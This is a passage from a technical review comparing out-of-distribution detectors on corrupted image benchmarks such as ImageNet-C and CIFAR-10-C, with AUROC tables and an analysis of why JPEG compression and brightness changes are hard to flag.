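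Brightness changes are harder to detect than JPEG compression, probably because of how CovariateFlow divides the image. Adding a constant to every pixel changes the blurred copy x_L but cancels out in x_H. The flow computes the probability of x_H given x_L, but not the probability of x_L itself. Snow may be hard to detect because the flakes add fine detail while the paler background has less, so the two effects partly cancel.

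The combined score detects strong noise almost perfectly but misses mild noise. For Gaussian noise, its AUROC is 51.7% at severity 1, 42.2% at severity 2 and 89.9% at severity 3. The likelihood's AUROC rises from 29.3% to 68.9% and 94.0% over the same levels, so noisy images are more probable than clean ones at severity 1 and less probable at severity 3. In between, their average likelihood matches that of clean images, so distance from the clean average barely separates the two.

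Noise alone should not make images more probable. Slightly brightened images are also more probable than clean ones in about 75% of pairs. This suggests that all the corrupted files are somewhat smoother than the clean ones, perhaps because of how the dataset's makers resized or saved them. On CIFAR-10-C, the combined score detects Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 99.5% even at severity 1.

### Reconstruction by a diffusion model

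A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To use it as a detector, Viviers and colleagues add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. An image unlike the training data should be harder to reconstruct. The score combines the average squared difference between pixel values with LPIPS, a distance between the features that another network computes for the two images.

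The amount of added noise determines which corruptions the detector can find. With a lot of noise, the model generates much of the image anew, so even a clean image differs from its reconstruction. Of the starting points that Viviers and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10-C, step 20 out of 1,000 gave the best average. Starting at step 150 and using LPIPS alone was better on Gaussian blur (78.5% against 71.0%) but much worse on Gaussian noise (64.6% against 92.8%).

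On ImageNet200-C, the diffusion detector scores 46.4% on JPEG, slightly below chance. Its score on brightness is lower still, and falls from 39.0% at severity 1 to 28.5% at severity 5. Strongly brightened images are apparently easier to reconstruct than clean ones, perhaps because bright areas lose detail when their pixel values reach the maximum.

### A different ranking on CIFAR-10-C

On CIFAR-10-C, CovariateFlow's combined score has an AUROC of 47.4% on JPEG compression, its lowest on any of the nineteen corruptions (the usual fifteen and four extra). The compression is milder in this dataset, but other pixel models can still detect it.

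The table includes two variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. The adversarial version adds a second network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. The other, VAE-FRL, uses the score −log p(x) − L(x), where p(x) is the image's likelihood under the model and L(x) is its size after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file. Simple images tend to have high likelihoods, and subtracting L(x) offsets this.

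| Corruption (AUROC, %) | GLOW, likelihood | GLOW, typicality | CovariateFlow, combined | Diffusion, step 20 | Adversarial autoencoder | VAE-FRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 76.9 | 10.9 |
| Contrast | 17.2 | 73.4 | 80.4 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 80.4 |
| Frost | 80.8 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 99.5 | 35.1 |
| Snow | 70.4 | 41.3 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 91.7 | 54.7 |
| Brightness | 66.8 | 39.6 | 57.9 | 51.5 | 89.2 | 54.8 |
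| Pixelate | 63.4 | 33.4 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 47.4 | 96.5 |
| Elastic transform | 37.7 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 59.3 |
| JPEG compression | 42.4 | 84.3 | 47.4 | 56.4 | 48.5 | 73.3 |

Typicality with GLOW reaches 84.3% on JPEG but only 0.2% on Gaussian noise. VAE-FRL detects pixelated images very well, probably because their uniform blocks compress into small files. The adversarial autoencoder detects brightness, snow and frost, which the flows detect poorly. But its average on ImageNet200-C is only 40.1%, so this success may depend on the dataset.

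Elastic transform is the hardest corruption for this group of models. Viviers and colleagues tested eleven combinations of model and score on it, and the best AUROC was 64.2%. The corruption moves parts of the image around but leaves their brightness and texture largely intact, so a model of local detail has little to detect.

### Leading digits and Benford's law

A simpler method uses one statistical rule instead of a trained model. Benford's law predicts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first in many natural collections of numbers:

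p(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the leading digit is 1 in 30.1% of cases and 9 in only 4.6%. O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, tested whether corruptions disturb this pattern. Their program converts an image to greyscale, cuts it into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. It then counts the leading digits of the coefficients and compares their distribution with Benford's law using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

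O'Mahony and colleagues applied the test to all 50,000 clean validation images and to four ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5:

- Glass blur and contrast raised the median divergence, and higher severities raised it further.
- Fog also raised the median above its value for clean images, but without the same steady increase.
- Gaussian noise did not raise it at severities 1 and 3, although there was a large jump between severities 3 and 5.

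The result for contrast is surprising, because multiplying a set of numbers by a constant doesn't change the distribution of their leading digits if they follow Benford's law exactly. Rounding may be the reason, since pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and a low-contrast image uses only a few of them.

O'Mahony and colleagues report medians but no AUROC, so it is unclear how many individual images the test would catch. The test does badly on mild and moderate noise, which flows detect easily in CIFAR-10-C. O'Mahony's team didn't try it on JPEG compression, which it might suit because JPEG uses the same transform on blocks of the same size. Forensic researchers have used leading digits to determine whether an image has gone through JPEG compression once or twice, as described in *On the use of Benford's law to detect GAN-generated images* (2020).

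### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025), in *DisCoPatch*, report much better results on full-size ImageNet-C. They train a variational autoencoder together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real image patches from artificial ones. Some of the artificial patches are reconstructions of real patches, which tend to lack fine detail, like blurred images. Others are generated from random numbers and can have too much fine detail. Only the discriminator is needed after training.

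DisCoPatch cuts each test image into 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels and averages their scores. The discriminator normalises its features using the mean and spread of the patches from that image, instead of the averages stored during training. The average AUROC on corruptions is 97.2% with this normalisation and 78.5% with group normalisation, which normalises each patch separately.

The table compares DisCoPatch with two detectors that use a classifier's features. MOODv2 uses BEiTv2, a vision transformer. RankFeat removes the dominant component from the features of a convolutional network.

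| Corruption (AUROC, %) | DisCoPatch, mean | MOODv2, mean | MOODv2, severity 5 | RankFeat, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 92.9 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 85.0 |
| Pixelate | 96.6 | 65.2 | 83.8 | 90.6 |
| Impulse noise | 99.8 | 66.2 | 78.9 | 96.4 |
| Shot noise | 99.8 | 67.7 | 80.1 | 94.0 |
| JPEG compression | 81.8 | 69.2 | 77.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrast | 96.7 | 70.3 | 86.4 | 89.1 |
| Snow | 97.7 | 71.3 | 77.2 | 94.8 |
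| Elastic transform | 97.7 | 71.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Motion blur | 98.7 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Frost | 98.2 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 94.8 |
| Zoom blur | 98.8 | 76.5 | 86.5 | 92.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 99.8 | 79.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| Glass blur | 99.3 | 79.9 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| Defocus blur | 98.9 | 83.7 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| Fog | 99.2 | 85.3 | 97.0 | 89.1 |

MOODv2 reports direct measurements for a vision transformer on all fifteen corruptions. Its AUROC on JPEG at severity 5 is 77.5%, somewhat above the 68% to 70% estimated earlier for softmax confidence on ViT-B/16.

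The results for DisCoPatch need more caution. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* measured an AUROC of 77.7% for it on ImageNet-C, about 20 points lower. In Caetano and colleagues' tests, it reached 91.4% even on brightness at severity 1, where MOODv2 is close to chance at 54.2%. The detector may be responding partly to differences in how the clean and corrupted files were prepared.

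A detector that relies on a network's final features can miss mild blur. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) tests whether a ViT-B/16 gives an image an unusually short feature vector. This test detects images averaged over 8-by-8-pixel blocks with an AUROC of 99%, but it does no better than chance (50%) on Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel or on halved contrast. DisCoPatch reached 98.3% on the mildest Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C.

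Some detectors are designed to ignore ordinary damage. *RealStats* (2026) describes a statistical test for AI-generated images that uses only real photographs as a reference. JPEG compression and mild blur hardly change its results on real photographs. This prevents the test from mislabeling damaged photographs as AI-generated, but it would make the test a poor detector of corruptions.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that any single score must miss some shifts if different images can have the same score. Changing the proportions of images that share a score changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. The proof does not identify which corruptions a given score will miss. The paper's method, DISC, records several measures of similarity at many stages of a diffusion model's denoising process, so it can help identify the type of shift as well as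 detect it.

### Which corruptions are hard for most detectors?

Most detectors have difficulty with brightness and JPEG compression, though at least one detector works on each of the fifteen corruptions. Caetano and colleagues tested eight classifier-based detectors, including MOODv2 and RankFeat. Brightness had the lowest average AUROC for all eight, and JPEG had the second lowest for six.

Other corruptions are hard only for certain methods. Typicality fails on noise, and likelihood fails on blur, fog and contrast, because the scores rate the corrupted images as more normal than clean ones. Snow and frost are difficult for the flows on ImageNet200-C, but DisCoPatch and RankFeat both exceed 94% on them. Elastic transform is difficult for the pixel models on CIFAR-10-C, but DisCoPatch detects it with an AUROC of 97.7% on full-size images.

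JPEG is the only corruption on which DisCoPatch's AUROC averages below 90%. The AUROC falls as compression gets stronger, from 83.6% at severity 1 to 78.1% at severity 5, while RankFeat's rises from 84.7% to 93.5%. At severity 5, six of the eight classifier-based detectors do better than DisCoPatch on JPEG, although DisCoPatch does better than all eight on average.

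## Why is JPEG compression so hard to flag?

JPEG compression leaves clear traces in the features of many image encoders, but the usual detection scores capture little of this. A supervised vision transformer still classifies most compressed images correctly, so scores computed from its output change little. Scores based on distances between features often miss JPEG compression too, probably because compression changes a photograph less than photographs differ from one another.

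### How JPEG compression works

JPEG saves space mainly by rounding off detail. The program that writes the file works in five steps:

1. Convert the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values. Most programs then halve the resolution of the colour channels in each direction, because people see colour less sharply than brightness.
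2. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and subtract 128 from every value, so that the values run from −128 to 127.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values of a block as 64 coefficients, one for each of 64 wave patterns.
4. Divide each coefficient by the matching entry in a quantisation table and round the result to the nearest whole number.
5. Store the whole numbers in a compact code that loses nothing.

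To open the file, a program multiplies the whole numbers by the same table entries and reverses the other steps. If f(x, y) is the value in column x and row y of a block, the transform in step 3 is

F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σ_x Σ_y f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, c(0) is 1/√2, and c(1) through c(7) are 1. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value, and larger u and v correspond to finer patterns.

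Nearly all the damage to the brightness channel comes from the rounding in step 4. The standard table for brightness has small entries for coarse patterns and large ones for fine patterns. The quality setting q scales the whole table. In the most widely used JPEG software, the scaling factor is 50/q for q below 50 and 2 − q/50 otherwise, and the program rounds each scaled entry to a whole number between 1 and 255.

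The table below shows what happens to a coefficient of 60 at two positions, one for a coarse pattern with a standard entry of 11 and one for the finest pattern with a standard entry of 99.

| Quality | Coarse pattern: scaled entry | Coarse pattern: 60 becomes | Finest pattern: scaled entry | Finest pattern: 60 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| 90 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 75 | 6 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
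| 25 | 22 | 66 | 198 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 55 | 255 | 0 |
| 7 | 79 | 79 | 255 | 0 |

At quality 25, for example, JPEG divides a coarse pattern's coefficient of 60 by 22, rounds the result from 2.7 to 3, and decodes it as 3 × 22 = 66. For the finest pattern, 60/198 = 0.3 rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears. Losing it changes the block's pixels by a root mean square of 60/8 = 7.5 brightness levels, compared with 6/8 = 0.75 for the error of 6 in the coarse pattern.

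ImageNet-C uses quality 25 at severity 1 and quality 7 at severity 5, and the settings in between are usually given as 18, 15 and 10. All are low enough to damage coarse structure as well. The standard quantization table entry for F(0, 0) is 16, so the average brightness of a block can change only in steps of 4 levels at quality 25 and about 14 at quality 7. These steps break a smooth sky into visible squares.

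### How far compression moves the features

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) measured how much corruptions change the features of a CLIP ViT-B/16. They computed the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the clean and corrupted versions of each image. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. They used the released ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C files, and also corrupted the images in CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species.

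| Images | Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | JPEG compression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | Motion blur | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet | Fog | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CUB | JPEG compression | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CUB | Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
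| CUB | Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CUB | Fog | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Motion blur | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On ImageNet, mild JPEG compression moves the features almost as far as mild noise, and at every severity it moves them about as far as fog. On the bird photographs, mild compression moves them further than mild noise, blur or fog. Noise and blur move them further than compression only at higher severities.

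Compression has this effect even though it changes the pixels much less. Zhang and colleagues measured pixel damage on ImageNet with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 log₁₀(255/e) decibels for a root mean square error of e brightness levels. A higher PSNR means less damage. They also used SSIM, which measures how well local structure survives and equals 1 for identical images. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier built on the CLIP features. Its accuracy on clean images is 75.5%.

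| Corruption | PSNR (dB), severity 1 → 5 | SSIM, severity 1 → 5 | Accuracy (%), severity 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 29.0 → 24.7 | 0.85 → 0.71 | 65 → 34 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.5 → 13.4 | 0.58 → 0.17 | 62 → 9 |
| Motion blur | 23.7 → 18.0 | 0.73 → 0.47 | 65 → 20 |
| Fog | 14.4 → 12.2 | 0.64 → 0.47 | 64 → 36 |

The strongest JPEG compression and the weakest noise both change pixels by about 15 levels, but the compression changes CLIP's features considerably more. It lowers their cosine similarity to 0.74, while the noise lowers it only to 0.86.

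How far features move also depends on the network. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares DINOv2's features for 800 ImageNet photographs before and after adding Gaussian noise. The average similarity was 0.95 at a noise standard deviation of 0.05 but only 0.39 at 0.3. CLIP's features still have a similarity of 0.59 at severity 5, where the nominal standard deviation is 0.38.

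A corruption can shift an image's features a long way and still be hard to detect, because the detector has only the corrupted image and cannot compare it with the clean original. Suppose a corruption shifts the features by 3 in some direction. If clean images vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 10, and both groups follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 58%. With a standard deviation of 1, the same shift gives 98%. JPEG compression could therefore shift features as far as fog does and still be harder to detect, if it shifts them in a direction where clean images already vary widely.

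### Is compression too familiar to stand out?

ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, so every clean image may already carry traces of compression. A network trained on these images might treat further compression as normal.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, provide evidence against a strong version of this explanation. They tested whether 47 pretrained encoders' features contain information about how an image was processed. For JPEG, they recompressed each image with one of six settings: quality 75, 85 or 95, at full or half colour resolution. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from its features. On ImageNet, the classifier was more than 80% accurate for some vision-language models, the group that includes CLIP, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

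These compression levels are far milder than those in ImageNet-C, and people often cannot see the difference. Ramos and colleagues also applied them on top of any compression the photographs already had. An encoder trained on JPEG files can still record compression. If anything, the models trained on web images, which are full of JPEG artefacts, record it best.

The same encoders also record information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide most of the object, then trained a linear classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer. With nine manufacturers, random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. Every vision-language model exceeded 20%, and some exceeded 30%.

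Some encoders keep these traces better than others. Self-supervised models, such as DINOv2, were generally the worst at predicting the JPEG setting. The best predictions came from a vision-language model with a convolutional design, so the highest figures do not apply to every vision transformer.

Training seems to explain part of the difference. Self-supervised training often rewards a network for giving similar features to differently coloured or blurred copies of an image. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. Adding these changes made a linear classifier much worse at predicting the JPEG setting, although none of them involved compression. But SigLIP's features contain relatively little information about JPEG even without such training, so other causes must matter too.

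A weaker version of the familiarity explanation remains plausible. If clean photographs have gone through different amounts of compression, their features will vary in the direction that compression moves them, and the Mahalanobis distance would then discount this shift. The linear classifier of Ramos and colleagues avoids this problem because it learns the direction from labelled examples, which a detector fitted only to clean images doesn't have.

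Even so, the JPEG traces in clean photographs differ slightly from the corruption. Programs usually shrink ImageNet photographs before a network classifies them, which blends neighbouring pixels and blurs the block boundaries left by the original compression. ImageNet-C applies JPEG compression after resizing, so the grid of 8-by-8 pixel blocks stays sharp. Training a detector on photographs never compressed as JPEGs would show how much familiarity with these traces makes the corruption harder to flag.

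### Does compression remove only details that classifiers ignore?

JPEG compression removes fine patterns first, and a classifier can often identify an object without them. For example, a dog remains recognisable after its fur loses some texture. This is consistent with ViT-B/16 losing little accuracy under the strongest compression.

Zhang and colleagues tested DCBM, a classifier that first measures how closely an image matches a bank of visual concepts. On ImageNet, mild JPEG compression lowered its accuracy from 70% to 58%, while mild noise lowered it to 54%. Compression did more harm than noise on bird images, where small details matter more because species often differ in small markings. Accuracy there fell from 76% to 49% under mild compression and to 57% under mild noise.

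The comparison is not perfectly controlled. CUB isn't part of ImageNet-C, and its photographs may have been a different size when the corruption was applied, which matters because shrinking an image after adding noise averages some of the noise away. Still, a second classifier built from named concepts showed the same reversal between ImageNet and CUB.

The loss of fine detail cannot fully explain why JPEG is hard to flag, because blur also removes fine detail and most detectors flag strong blur more easily. At the quality settings used in ImageNet-C, JPEG also shifts the brightness of whole blocks and creates edges between them.

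Ramos and colleagues also showed that compression can affect what a model predicts. They classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the training images. When the training images of the correct class had a different JPEG setting from the test image and all the others shared its setting, accuracy fell for many encoders, because some neighbours were close only through similar compression. JPEG had a greater influence than sharpening, resizing or interpolation method. When all the training images had one setting and the test image another, accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with matching settings.

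That last result matters for detection. Compression that affects every image alike leaves most nearest-neighbour predictions intact, even in encoders that record it clearly.

### Does the damage vary too much between images?

The errors that JPEG introduces depend on the image. At quality 25, a coefficient of 60 in the coarse pattern becomes 66, but a coefficient of 50 becomes 44. The pattern therefore gains contrast in one image and loses it in another, so many of these errors cancel when averaged over a collection. JPEG may also leave a plain wall almost unchanged while removing most of a lawn's texture, whereas noise has the same strength everywhere except in very dark and very bright areas.

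Some of the damage from JPEG compression follows a fixed pattern. Compression removes fine detail far more often than it adds any, and the block edges it creates are always eight pixels apart. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each 16-pixel patch of a ViT-B/16 contains exactly four blocks, with their edges in the same places in every patch, so the patch embedding could in principle respond to those edges. The blocks do not line up as neatly with the 14-pixel patches of a ViT-L/14.

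The linear classifiers' success also suggests that compression shifts the features of different images in a common direction. A linear classifier adds up the features with fixed weights, so it can recognise a JPEG setting in new images only if that setting changes the weighted sum consistently. Bao and colleagues' adaptation method recovered more of CLIP's accuracy under JPEG than under Gaussian noise, which also suggests a common shift.

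Variation between images may still weaken detection, since the shift can be larger for some images than others even when its direction is the same. A detector would then catch compressed photographs of grass or fur more often than those of clear sky. Reporting detection rates separately for smooth and textured images would test this.

### Does the network's output change too little?

For a supervised ViT-B/16, softmax confidence and similar scores probably miss JPEG compression mainly because it reduces the model's accuracy only slightly. The AUROC of these scores closely follows the loss in accuracy.

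The explanation does not apply to CLIP. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, strong JPEG compression and strong fog reduced a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy by about the same amount and moved the features about equally far. The two might therefore be about equally hard to detect with a score computed from such a classifier's output, but Zhang and colleagues did not test detection scores. MOODv2, which uses a different network, detects strong fog much better than strong JPEG compression.

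A score that reduces the output to one number can miss even a large change in that output. DCBM converts its concept scores into 2,048 nearly equal values that add up to 1, then rescales each according to how much it normally varies. At severity 5, corruption changed which concept was strongest after rescaling in 91% of ImageNet images, averaged over ten corruptions. JPEG compression changed it in 93% at that severity and in 61% even when mild.

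Yet the entropy of the values before rescaling, which measures how evenly they are spread, changed by less than 0.001, and their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares, changed by less than 0.1%. An alarm based on either number would have missed the damage. DCBM is an extreme case because its values are so nearly equal, but softmax confidence and energy also discard which class scores highest and how the others rank.

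### JPEG compression in every ImageNet-C file

Every released ImageNet-C file is lightly compressed, but this matters least for the JPEG corruption, because saving a heavily compressed image once more changes it very little. At quality 85, a typical setting for light compression, the scaled entry for the coarse pattern in the example is 3. A coefficient that has already become 66 stays at 66, one that has become 55 changes only to 54, and the missing fine patterns stay missing.

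Saving changes a noisy image more. Before saving, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 (severity 1) should give a PSNR of about 21.9 decibels. Zhang and colleagues measured 24.5 on the released files, or little more than half the squared error. Storage could explain most of the gap. If the files keep colour at half resolution, each stored colour value averages four pixels and has a quarter of the original noise variance. The predicted PSNR is then about 24.3. The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because comparing greyscale copies of the images would also raise the PSNR, to about 25.4.

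Less pixel error doesn't necessarily help a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reported in 2019 that models performed worse on the released JPEG-compressed files than on the same corruptions applied in memory. Compression may turn fine random noise into coarser patterns that are more misleading.

The light compression used to store the images is probably not why JPEG is hard to flag, since a detector that responds to light compression should also respond to heavy compression. The greater risk is that storage compression makes the other corruptions look too easy to detect, as it may for DisCoPatch. But DisCoPatch does worst on JPEG, so it cannot simply be measuring the amount of compression.

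### Why is mild noise so hard to find on ImageNet200-C?

CovariateFlow's combined score detects the mildest Gaussian noise almost perfectly on CIFAR-10-C but does little better than chance on ImageNet200-C. The likelihoods that Viviers and colleagues report suggest that the corrupted and clean ImageNet200 files differ in some way besides the intended corruption. At severity 1, all fifteen corruptions give ImageNet200-C images a higher likelihood than clean ones, even impulse noise, which should lower it. On CIFAR-10-C, the same kind of model assigns mildly noisy, brightened and pixelated images a lower likelihood than clean ones.

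Saving the images as JPEG files could explain the ImageNet200-C results, because it would hide much of the mild noise and leave strong noise easy to detect. Suppose mild noise has a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels. The cosine transform preserves this, so the noise in each coefficient also has a standard deviation of 10. At quality 85, JPEG divides the coefficient for the finest pattern by 30 and rounds the result, so any coefficient between −15 and 15 becomes zero. Where the photograph itself has little detail, this removes about 87% of the noise coefficients for that pattern, but only 24% if the noise has a standard deviation of 50.

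Resizing is another possible cause. Viviers and colleagues warn that it can significantly alter the statistics of fine detail. If the makers of the clean and corrupted sets shrank the photographs with different methods, one set would be smoother than the other before any corruption. Shrinking an image after adding noise would also weaken the noise. The strength of the noise and the quality of the trained flow may also differ between the two datasets.

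The reported scores are not enough to tell these causes apart. The simplest check would be to put clean images through the same resizing and saving steps as the corrupted ones and run the detector on them. Any deviation from 50% AUROC would then come from those steps alone.

### When compression seems to improve detection

Zhou and Wang found a similar problem in tests of detectors for AI-generated images. They used 800 real ImageNet photographs and 700 images from seven generators. The real photographs had been JPEG files, and the generated images were lossless PNG files.

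One of the detectors passes an image through an autoencoder and measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This difference is usually smaller for generated images. When Zhou and Wang compressed all the images to quality 50, this detector's AUROC rose from 74.0% to 76.2%. They attribute the increase partly to file format, because only the real photographs had already lost some detail to JPEG.

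To remove this difference, they first saved every image as a JPEG of quality 95. The AUROC then rose only from 74.9% to 76.0%. Nearly all the remaining increase came from images generated by BigGAN, where the AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.9%. A version of the detector that used another network to compare images got steadily worse with compression, as expected.

Resizing had a much larger effect than file format. With the second version of the detector, the AUROC on BigGAN images was 91.1% when Zhou and Wang resized every image to a common scale and 52.8% when they kept the original resolution. For Midjourney images, keeping the original resolution worked better. A detector's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on resizing, which many papers barely mention.

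Zhou and Wang did not study ImageNet-C, and correcting the file format changed their results on uncompressed images by at most one point. But their correction would be easy to apply to ImageNet-C by saving the clean validation images the same way as the corrupted ones. Comparisons that skip this step are least reliable for mild corruptions, where the intended damage is small.

### Do the same reasons apply to brightness, pixelate and elastic transform?

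Brightness, pixelate and elastic transform are also hard for at least some methods to detect, but not always for the same reasons as JPEG. The accuracy figures in the table are for ViT-B/16 at severity 5.

| Possible reason | JPEG compression | Brightness | Pixelate | Elastic transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs vary in a similar way | Yes, though encoders still record it | Yes | Partly | Partly |
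| Mainly fine detail is lost | Yes, but not only | No | Yes | No |
| The change differs between images | Partly | Little | Partly | Yes |
| Accuracy lost | 16 points | 6 points | 17 points | 38 points |

Brightness is the clearest example of a familiar change that barely affects the prediction. Photographs already differ in exposure, and many training methods deliberately vary image brightness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models and found that robustness to brightness was among the better predictors of robustness to newly collected photographs. This fits the idea that brightness resembles natural variation, although a correlation between models is only indirect evidence.

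The brightness corruption removes almost no fine detail. In a grey image, adding 0.1 to every value raises F(0, 0) by 204 in each block and leaves the other 63 coefficients unchanged, unless pixels reach the maximum. The change is also nearly the same for every image, so a change that is similar across images is not enough to make a corruption easy to flag.

**Pixelate** is the corruption most similar to JPEG compression. Both remove fine detail, create square blocks and lower ViT-B/16's accuracy by almost the same amount. But pixelate's blocks are perfectly uniform, which is rare in a photograph. This probably explains why VAE-FRL detects pixelated CIFAR-10 images much better than JPEG-compressed ones.

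Elastic transform is hard for pixel models to detect for a different reason than JPEG. It leaves local texture largely intact, it displaces each image differently, and real objects vary in shape. It reduces ViT-B/16's accuracy far more than JPEG does, so scores based on that model's output should detect it more easily. MOODv2 also detects elastic transform better than JPEG at severity 5.

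## What would make the hard corruptions detectable?

JPEG compression becomes easy to flag if the detector is trained on damaged images or can score dozens of images together. A 2026 monitor trained on damaged images separates JPEG-compressed photographs from clean ones with an AUROC above 99.9% at every severity. Scoring images together requires no examples of damage, and averaging a weak score over 50 images can raise the AUROC from 60% to about 96%.

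### Training on damaged images

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, added a damage monitor to object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in an image. The monitor is a small extra network that reads the object detector's features at several layers and turns them into a vector of length 1. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a random sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by compression. The pool covers blur, noise, compression, brightness, colour, spatial distortion, and sharpness or contrast.
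2. Apply the same sequence to two different clean photographs and train the monitor to give them similar vectors. The photographs show different things, so the damage is what they have in common.
3. Train the monitor to give dissimilar vectors to images with different damage. These include enlarged central crops of the damaged images, which have slightly lower resolution.
4. Average the vectors of clean training images to get a prototype. A new image's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its vector and the prototype.

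An object detector learns to ignore the corruption that the monitor must learn to detect, whatever the image shows. When Becker and colleagues trained one network to do both tasks, it became worse at finding objects, so their main version trains the monitor in a separate branch and leaves the object detector unchanged.

They tested it on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using the ImageNet-C corruptions. The table includes spatter, one of the four extra corruptions.

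| Corruption (AUROC, %) | Similar damage in training | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Yes | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.95 |
| Pixelate | Yes | 99.96 | 99.94 | 99.92 |
| Contrast | Yes | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Brightness | Yes | 54.7 | 89.5 | 98.6 |
| Elastic transform | Partly | 92.7 | 90.8 | 89.0 |
| Fog | No | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Frost | No | 87.5 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
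| Snow | No | 82.9 | 92.2 | 99.3 |
| Spatter | No | 55.0 | 87.0 | 99.9 |

COCO's clean photographs are also JPEG files, so the monitor can distinguish heavy compression from ordinary compression. Differences in how the files were saved probably don't explain the result. If every corrupted file had slight extra compression, a monitor this sensitive to compression would also have flagged mildly brightened images.

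With the corruptions mixed together, the monitor's AUROC rises from 88.6% at severity 1 to 97.1% at severity 5. General-purpose scores computed from the same object detector's features do much worse, with the Mahalanobis distance rising from 62.9% to 74.6% and nearest neighbours from 65.9% to 78.9%.

Most existing image-quality models do no better than these scores. One exception is BRISQUE, a pixel-based quality measure from 2012, which goes from 74.7% to 82.5%. ARNIQA, a network trained to recognise types of damage, reaches only 60.2% at severity 5 when its predicted quality rating is used as the score. Using the distance between its internal vector and a clean prototype instead gives 85.7%, so the rating loses much of the information in that vector. These figures are for the mixture, and JPEG alone could be easier or harder to detect.

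Becker and colleagues did not use a plain vision transformer. Their approach would probably work on one, because linear classifiers can predict JPEG settings from the features of many encoders, but that remains a prediction.

### Does the monitor know only the damage it has seen?

The monitor's training included compression, so its JPEG result is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar corruptions. Fog, frost and snow are a better test because none of them was in the training pool. The monitor detects fog almost perfectly, and frost and snow fairly well.

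Becker and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to label images as clean or damaged, using the same features and degradations. On the mixture it reached 85.4% at severity 1 and 90.2% at severity 5, below the monitor at both. Learning to distinguish kinds of damage seems to carry over to new corruptions better than learning only whether an image is damaged. However, much of this advantage comes from the enlarged crops. Without them, the monitor's AUROC at severity 5 drops to 91.5%.

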